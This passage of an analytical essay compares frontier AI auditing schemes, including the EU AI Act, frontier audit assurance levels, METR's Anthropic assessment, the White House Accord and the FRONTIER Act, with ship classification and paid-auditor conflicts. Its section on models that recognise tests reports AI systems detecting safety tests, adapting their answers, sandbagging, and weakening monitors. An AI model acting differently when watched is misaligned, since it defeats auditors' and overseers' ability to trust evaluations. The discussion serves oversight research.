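| Loss of the certificate | The flag state generally cancels the ship's legal certificates for construction and equipment | The provider can no longer lawfully sell a system that needs the certificate; a self-assessed system has none to lose |

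The Act has a clear advantage over ship classification because the assessors don't write the rules. A notified body cannot attract customers by easing the requirements, and a company can use the same standard whichever assessor it chooses. But a classification society learns from its own surveys and can amend its rules without waiting for anyone else, as ClassNK did after the MOL Comfort. Under the Act, a notified body that discovers a new type of failure has to persuade a standards committee to act. Late standards have already helped to delay the whole high-risk regime.

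Ship classification is much stricter about the examination itself, since no shipowner may certify the hull of their own tanker. The best argument for internal control is that the provider knows the system better than anyone, and there may be too few competent assessors for every hiring tool and exam-marking program in Europe. If all of them needed a notified body in December 2027, long queues or hurried assessments would be likely. Under the Act, the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III areas after considering how well internal control works and whether enough assessors are available.

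This argument is weaker for systems that can do serious harm without anyone noticing. A faulty lift is likely to attract attention, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns that the software was biased. The provider may not know either, and has little commercial reason to check carefully. It would make sense to start any extension with these systems.

When a notified body is involved, the provider usually chooses and pays it, just as a shipowner chooses and pays a classification society. The Omnibus changes this for some large technology companies. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model or into a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body that acts on its behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the work is poor. The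 company still pays the notified body directly. The notified body's position is similar to that of a recognised organisation working for a flag state, except that it answers to the Commission for the whole assessment and has no separate private rules to apply.

Like DNV's event-based reassessment, the rule on substantial modifications suits software that changes often but normally relies on the provider to decide whether a change requires reassessment. A fixed maximum interval between audits, such as a year, would give notified bodies a regular chance to look for undeclared modifications, though Tarnholm would still release about four versions between visits.

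Losing a certificate could have legal consequences as serious for an AI provider as for a shipowner. Market surveillance authorities can order a company to stop selling a system or to take existing copies out of use. They are the closest equivalent to port inspectors, because they can also act against self-assessed systems. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand access, inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions on violations.

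Jacobs and colleagues point out that a CE mark, by which a provider declares that its product conforms to EU law, does not protect the provider from product liability. But an AI provider may face less commercial pressure than a shipowner, whose insurers, lenders and charterers all consider the ship's class. A stadium might keep using software that had lost its certificate until a regulator ordered it to stop, unless its contract or insurer required it to stop sooner.

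## Audits of frontier AI developers

A notified body under the EU AI Act assesses one AI system for a stated purpose. A frontier developer, which builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, has many models at once, and its staff may use some of them long before the public can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues therefore proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside auditors examine the whole company.

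The proposal covers developers whose models are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would need access to non-public information. The audits would address four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

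The paper has 48 authors, who do not necessarily agree with all of it. Several work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and these would probably gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

### Why the whole company

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor assesses the thing examined correctly but reaches the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, an auditor might test a public chatbot thoroughly and find it well controlled, while the company's researchers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions and permission to change important software. Customers who read the audit would learn nothing about the greater danger from the internal model.

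The same model can also become riskier when the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. Safe components may be unsafe in combination, as when an AI agent combines many harmless steps into a harmful action. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights, or parameters, less securely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

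Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of how a company uses its chips can reveal a large undisclosed training run. Interviews and internal documents can show who has the power to stop a release, and whether anyone has ever used it.

Shipping splits this work between class surveys of the ship and safety-management audits of the company. The proposal combines the two, which makes sense for models that only the developer's staff use. Unlike an unfinished ship, an unreleased model can already be in use on the company's computers, so an inspection just before release would come too late for some of the risks.

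### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve. Each grade, called an AI Assurance Level (AAL), implies a duration and depth of access. The table gives their estimates from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of a system from outside, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Rules out glaring problems, but relies heavily on the company's word | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
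| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Partial view of the model's inner workings; safety documents, records of computing use, staff interviews | Can expose negligence and selective reporting, but not hidden systems or sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Complete access to models, training data, staff and decisions; extensive automatic monitoring | Can expose most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment | Several million dollars a year |
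| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Holds even if the company is determined to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and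 China.

The levels grade the audit rather than the company, so an AAL-3 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer's safeguards are poor. A hurried customer may well assume that a company with a higher level is safer, so auditors should always publish the level together with the conclusion. The word "audit" could also mislead, because an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

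### When a finding lapses

A finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach conditions to each finding, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changes materially, the finding would automatically be downgraded or marked as uncertain until an auditor reviews it.

Suppose an auditor examines a chatbot in March and finds that it gives little help to hackers. At the time, the chatbot can write programs but cannot run them. In April the developer adds a tool that lets it run them. The model is the same, but nobody has tested it with the tool, so the March finding lapses.

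Like the suspension of a ship's class, the lapsing of audit findings depends on somebody noticing the change. An AAL-1 auditor has usually left by the time the developer adds a tool. At AAL-2, auditors check that customers are getting the model the auditors examined, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in its answers. Extensive automatic monitoring begins only at AAL-3. Lapsing would therefore work worst at AAL-1, the only level that was feasible when the paper came out.

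At that level the developer has to report its own changes, and it may prefer not to, just as a shipowner may prefer not to report a damaged hull. It may also disagree in good faith with the auditor about whether a change matters. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

### What shipping could add

An appendix to the proposal draws lessons from food safety, consumer products, the engineering of safety-critical systems, aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing (where companies hire experts to attack their own computer systems). It does not mention shipping.

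The appendix's examples cover some of the same problems. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the American aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In a survey of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator, 39% perceived undue pressure from management. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it. These cases support the appendix's argument for independent auditors at least as well as the Erika would have.

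Shipping would have been a more useful comparison for what happens when a company changes its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Under the IACS transfer rules, a ship that moves to a new classification society must still complete any overdue repairs. Similarly, a new AI auditor could be required to obtain the previous auditor's unresolved findings before publishing its own.

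### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, has come closest to this kind of audit in practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible, and it showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic risk report, on the automation of AI research, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

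For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to understand each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. However, they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

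METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how the analyst treats the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

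Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what they covered.

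Anthropic's reason is credible, and publishing methods for faster AI research could itself be dangerous. But outsiders cannot check the central conclusion, and some have drawn large inferences from it. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, possibly less than a year away. It would help if a public body could read the unredacted report, as the European Commission's inspectors can read ship survey reports. Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body to receive unredacted reports at AAL-3.

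The access revealed something the public could not have found out alone. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A speed-up of 1.97 is short of a doubling, but the public wording is misleading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

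The assessment falls between the two lower assurance levels. Its length, interviews and use of internal data resemble AAL-2, but it addressed one question about the company and did not test most of the company's safeguards. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving model capabilities. AAL-2 auditors would normally see records of that division. METR had not reached a conclusion on the matter. A ship surveyor who could not enter a ballast tank would not record it as sound. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

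METR had less of a financial conflict of interest than a classification society does, because Anthropic did not pay it, although Anthropic did supply free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

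### The White House Accord

Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily. Six companies have now promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, an agreement released on 29 September 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

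| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises |

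The promises are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Under the SOLAS convention, a shipowner cannot comply just by signing a contract with a classification society, because the ship itself has to meet the requirements.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditors start a month before each company has to finish writing its own standards. An auditor who starts in January may have little to check the company against except its existing policies. This resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which the company chooses many of the objectives that the auditor later checks.

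Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity and AI assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that had helped to design its safety controls.

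Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could shut out some of its competitors. The objection is still sound, because the accord has no equivalent of flag-state authorisation or of the IMO's code for recognised organisations. A three-week AAL-1 engagement and several years of AAL-3 oversight would both count as hiring an auditor, although the first might cost $300,000 and the second several million dollars a year. If the companies agreed on a minimum level and published it, outsiders would at least know what kind of audit to expect.

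The field should be able to audit six companies at the lower assurance levels, so a shortage of auditors is not a good reason to choose the weakest option. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. Repeating it at six companies would take about 165, or between three and four people working for a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. Whole-company audits would need far more labour than METR's single question did, and AAL-3 audits of every developer are out of reach for now.

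### A new model every twelve days

The accord does not specify how often an auditor should return. The ship's annual survey is the obvious interval to copy, but an AI developer can release several models in a year. On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

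Four models in seven weeks is one about every 12 days. Over a year, that would be

52 × 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 30 models.

Four models in seven weeks is a rate of about 30 a year, so an annual survey that examined only the newest model would miss 29. This rate is probably too high for a whole year, because companies often release related models close together. If the first of the four came out at the start of the seven weeks, the three gaps between releases suggest only about 22 models a year. Even if a developer released ten models a year, an annual survey would miss nine of them.

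More frequent surveys help less than one might expect. The following table assumes 30 releases a year and three weeks' work for each review. For illustration, it also assumes that five of the releases are major changes and 25 are minor variants.

| Arrangement | Models examined | Work for the auditors | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual survey | 1 of 30 | 3 weeks | A major new model can go unexamined for a year |
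| Quarterly survey | 4 of 30 | 12 weeks | A major new model can go unexamined for three months |
| Review of every release | 30 of 30 | 90 weeks | One team cannot keep up |
| Review triggered by major changes | 5 of 30 | 15 weeks | Somebody has to decide what counts as major |

Reviewing every release would require two teams working almost all year. At the AAL-1 prices that Brundage and colleagues estimate, the reviews would cost $9 million to $18 million, more than they expect a year of AAL-3 oversight to cost. The actual cost would be lower because reviewing a model similar to one already reviewed should take less time. Still, a company with this many releases might do better to let one auditor stay permanently than to keep commissioning separate audits. With longer audits, new models can come out before the audit is finished. A developer releasing models at Google DeepMind's pace would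 have released six in the eleven weeks that METR spent at Anthropic.

Event-triggered review uses auditors' time much better than a quarterly survey. For little more work, it examines all five major models, while the survey might catch four minor ones. DNV's method for AI relies on events for the same reason. Annual visits are mostly enough for ships because steel corrodes slowly, so most of a surveyor's findings still hold six months later.

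The rule that triggers a new audit should compare each model with the last one an auditor examined. If developers had to call the auditor only when a model scored more than five points higher than its predecessor on an agreed test, six releases that each gained four points would raise the score by 24 points without a review. Under a comparison with the last audited model, the second release would trigger a review, with a gain of eight points. The rule should also apply from the time staff begin to use a model for real work, because a trigger tied to public release would miss any model that the company keeps for itself.

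Annual audits would remain useful for the parts of a company that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and monitoring settings and behaviour automatically. A scheduled audit also gives the auditor a chance to find a training run that the company failed to report.

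### Models that recognise a test

A ship's owner can clean the ship and brief the crew before a survey, but this does not change the thickness of the plates in the ballast tank. Advanced AI models, however, can act differently when they are being tested. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

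OpenAI has noticed the same tendency in its newer models, which can often detect tests and may give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal that a scenario is a test.

The effect on an audit could be large. Let *q* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real, and *s* the share of tests in which it suspects a test. If it always behaves well when suspicious, the auditor will see misbehaviour at a rate of

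(1 − *s*) × *q*

Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of real cases. If it never suspected a test, an auditor would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 tests. With *s* at 96%, the observed failure rate falls to 0.04%, and the auditor would need about 7,500 tests to have the same chance. An auditor who stopped at 1,000 tests would have a 67% chance of seeing no failures and might reasonably, but wrongly, report a nearly clean result.

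This is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may be unsure, or may behave the same way whatever it concludes. It may also suspect a test when it is dealing with real customers, and a model that behaved well because it always suspected a test would do little harm. The 96% figure does not measure how much the model's behaviour differs between tests and real use, which is what matters. However, an auditor who relies on the model's written reasoning to detect suspicion would miss any that the model did not write down.

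Auditors can make tests more realistic by using real data and tools that respond as they would in ordinary work. At AAL-2 and above, they can look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They can also test some of a company's safeguards through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the staff who run them. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would undermine this kind of test, and they want legal protection for researchers who must break a company's terms of use to carry it out. An unannounced port inspection has a similar advantage over a survey the shipowner has booked.

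Another option is to monitor what models do in real use, which developers commonly do by having one AI model review the actions and written reasoning of another. This is also becoming harder, because several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, the AI Security Institute found. *Loss of Oversight*, a wider study of the problem by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts from developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. Bot Mutiny reported that outside researchers have also found weaknesses in the system one leading developer uses to monitor its own AI agents, so an auditor should not rely on a company's monitoring records without checking them.

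An auditor who reports that a model passed 1,000 tests should at least state in how many of them the model appeared to suspect it was being tested, and whether it behaved differently in the rest. If it appeared to suspect this in 960 of them, only 40 results clearly resemble ordinary use.

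## Licensed private verifiers and the problem of who pays them

Under the White House Accord, an AI developer can hire any auditor it likes. Several laws and bills would have a government license the auditors first. Supporters call these licensed auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government sets the safety outcome, and the IVO works out how to check for it. The IMO's goal-based standards for ships divide the work similarly.

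### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete for clients by finding better or cheaper ways to reach the outcomes the government had chosen.

For example, a government might decide that a chatbot should almost never help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. One private regulator might have biologists question the chatbot for weeks, while another might train a second AI model to look for harmful answers. The chatbot's developer could hire either. A regulator whose clients kept missing the target would lose its licence.

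Hadfield and Clark think that legislators lack the specialised knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of the current proposals, notes that their supporters also argue that rules fixed in advance cannot keep pace with the technology and that competition disciplines private verifiers. The argument about pace is a good one, since even IACS took three years to bring in new rules after the loss of the MOL Comfort. But competition improves the tests only if the customers want better tests.

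*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers could opt in to oversight by a private body, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise several such bodies so that different approaches could compete. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has since turned the idea into model legislation.

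Like Brundage and colleagues, Ball wants private bodies to oversee the whole company, partly because developers now update their models almost weekly. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law by exchanging it directly. Classification societies can already do this, which helped ClassNK's panel investigate the MOL Comfort.

The weakness of an opt-in system is that a developer will join only if

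*L* > *C*

where *L* is what it expects to save in lawsuits and *C* is the cost of meeting the standard and paying the verifier. Suppose a developer expects to save $40 million a year. One verifier's standard would cost it $60 million to meet and another's $25 million. The developer would reject the first verifier and hire the second, even if the first standard prevented far more harm. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and they would have to be strong.

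With a lenient verifier, misuse would be more likely, and victims could no longer recover their losses from the developer. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but a fraudster in another country may be impossible to find.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees that day, with no later action as of early September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a committee to take up the bill that month and add language on containing AI systems. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends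 in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An official could raise this threshold but not lower it, so the bill would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer. Developers fall into three tiers by size. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. They may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

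A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It must also retain an IVO, which judges whether the framework itself is good enough. The IVO's work includes models that only the developer's staff use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its own choice of benchmarks and methods for the government to approve.

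The U.S. House of Representatives text sets an odd safety standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with $20 billion of expected benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Ship classification rules, by contrast, do not allow a weaker hull for a more valuable cargo. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, and the developer is the best source of information about them.

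The provisions on access are much better. The IVO can ask for unredacted records and must describe in its report any important limits on what it could see. The public gets a redacted version, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can read the full one. This would have helped with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

The IVO must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding. Brundage and colleagues similarly want findings to lapse. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold an unfavourable one.

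Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak. The bill then works as follows:

1. By 15 March the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections.
2. Within seven days the IVO must give its opinion on whether this is adequate.
3. By 31 March the developer must publish the redacted report and send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion.

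If the IVO considers the developer's plan inadequate, the verification provisions alone do not require the developer to do more. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, and future regulations could require some corrections. By contrast, a shipowner who ignores a condition of class faces suspension once the deadline passes.

The bill is far stricter about emergencies. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend work on the model or suspend its use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Most safety problems will probably fall between a minor weakness and an imminent catastrophe,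 and for those the IVO's main power is to publish its findings.

A favourable report does not protect the developer from lawsuits, but the IVO is almost completely immune if a catastrophe occurs. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property could not sue the IVO even if it had lied.

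The immunity has a purpose, since few verifiers could insure themselves against a disaster costing billions of dollars. But it goes further than necessary. A high cap on damages would be a better compromise, as it would be for ships.

The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems it finds but less reason to look for them, because a lenient IVO may work for years before anyone discovers a failure.

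Much therefore depends on the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, licensing and model changes. Developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to retain an IVO. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first licence came in January 2028, developers might have no IVO until January 2029.

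### The states

Connecticut has gone furthest in law with its General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), enacted in May. Its IVO pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to the company BABL AI. The act also regulates companion chatbots and the use of AI in employment, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*.

The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of an April version of the bill described the pilot as a test of whether third parties could help ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and the results must be evaluated. Companies take part voluntarily.

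Virginia's legislature ordered a study in April 2026, but the state has no licences or tests yet. California's SB 813, which would have offered developers a shield from tort liability, failed in the 2026 session.

| | FRONTIER Act (pending) | Connecticut pilot (enacted) | California SB 813 (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the verifier | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Department of Consumer Protection | The state attorney general |
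| Who selects it | The developer | The company that volunteers | The developer |
| Who pays it | Not specified, but probably the developer | Probably the company | Probably the developer |
| What it checks | Whether the developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Whether AI products meet outcomes set by the state | Whether the developer meets a private body's standards |
| What failure triggers | Recommended corrections; possibly an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | No certification | No liability shield |
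| What a pass earns | A favourable public report | Help in court, but not full protection | A shield from tort liability |

Connecticut's approach to liability is more sensible than California's would have been. A company can use a certificate in court as evidence that it took some care, but the victim can still try to prove that the care was inadequate.

The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, independent verification and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. Connecticut's pilot would probably survive because it is voluntary and deals with products more generally. But a state that found the federal IVOs too lenient could not require stricter ones.

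### Paying one's own judge

The main objection to all these schemes is that developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. The FRONTIER Act does not specify who pays an IVO, but each very large developer would retain a licensed one "of its choice", in the words of the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. AI Frontiers argues that this gives IVOs a financial incentive that could conflict with high safety standards. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but finds that it falls short of truly independent verification.

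Shipowners have chosen and paid their classification societies for more than a century, and most large societies have good inspection records. That is some evidence that the arrangement can work. But those societies operate under port inspections and rules on transferring ships between societies, and AI verifiers have no equivalent. The inspection figures also cannot show how strict the societies would be if someone else paid them.

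An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more direct evidence. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 factories for two years, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving the other 240 under the old one.

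For the factories in the new system, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

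The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems, so it wasn't only because the new system had more honest auditors.

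Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This matters because more honest reports would have done the public little good if the factories had ignored them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have invented the readings without visiting the site. Copying only the central fund might therefore achieve less than a legislator expects.

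Gujarat's auditors also had an easier job than an IVO would. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare readings, but two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. A lenient judgement is therefore harder to prove than an invented number, which makes back-checks of AI assessments less reliable. It also makes the choice of auditor more important, because a developer can look for a verifier whose honest opinions suit it.

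AI companies and their verifiers may be more honest than Gujarat's factories and auditors were, because frontier developers face much more public attention and some assessors care a great deal about safety. But the experiment shows that a compulsory audit system can fail badly while producing reports that look normal.

### A handful of clients

A large classification society classes thousands of ships, so it can lose an owner who dislikes a strict survey without much harm. An IVO for frontier AI would have very few clients. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill covers only a "handful of companies".

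The effect on a verifier's incentives is easy to estimate. Let *s* be the share of its revenue that comes from one client and *q* the added chance that a strict report drives this client away. Let *d* be the chance that a lenient report costs the verifier its licence, and with it all its revenue. If the verifier cares only about fees, leniency pays when

*q* × *s* > *d*

The next table assumes that a strict report adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the client leaves. It also assumes that six developers need an IVO, pay the same fee and are divided equally among the IVOs.

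| Certifier (invented figures) | Revenue lost if one client leaves | Chance of losing the licence needed to deter leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Society with 10,000 similar ships; the client owns 50 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| One IVO with all six developers | 17% | 3.3% |
| One of three IVOs, with two developers each | 50% | 10% |
| One of six IVOs, with one developer each | 100% | 20% |

The government would need to be a hundred times as likely to catch a lenient IVO with two clients as a lenient classification society. This calculation leaves out the verifier's reputation and conscience, which could make the verifier stricter. But it also leaves out staff who would lose their jobs if the client left, and who may feel more pressure to keep the client than the owners do.

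The table also shows a conflict within the idea of a regulatory market. Licensing more IVOs gives developers more choice and may produce better tests, but it makes each IVO more dependent on its clients. A single IVO would have little reason to worry about losing clients, because developers could not switch to another. But it would also have little reason to improve, and any problem its tests missed could go undetected in every frontier model.

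An IVO with two clients could hardly meet the EU's rule that a classification society must not depend substantially on one company. It could reduce that dependence by earning money elsewhere, for instance by checking hiring software, but selling other services to the same developers would increase it. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to be independent of the AI industry, so the Under Secretary would have to decide how an IVO could meet that requirement when its assessment fees might come entirely from the industry.

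The bill's sponsors evidently expect some difficulty here, as they would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence. The reports could guide later amendments, but by then IVOs and developers would already have established relationships.

### Other ways to choose and pay

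The simplest change would be to pool the fees, with developers paying a levy to the government and the government paying the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act offers a possible model, since it would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of a compulsory register. If six very large developers each paid $5 million a year for verification, the levy would raise $30 million. The smallest of them would pay about 0.15% of its yearly spending on AI.

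Pooling does little if the developer still chooses the IVO, because the money would follow that choice and a lenient IVO would still attract clients. Somebody else therefore has to assign the IVO. The Under Secretary could pick one at random from those with the right expertise, and the developer could object only for a stated reason, such as an assessor who used to work for a rival. The assignment could last three years, with no option for the developer to end it early.

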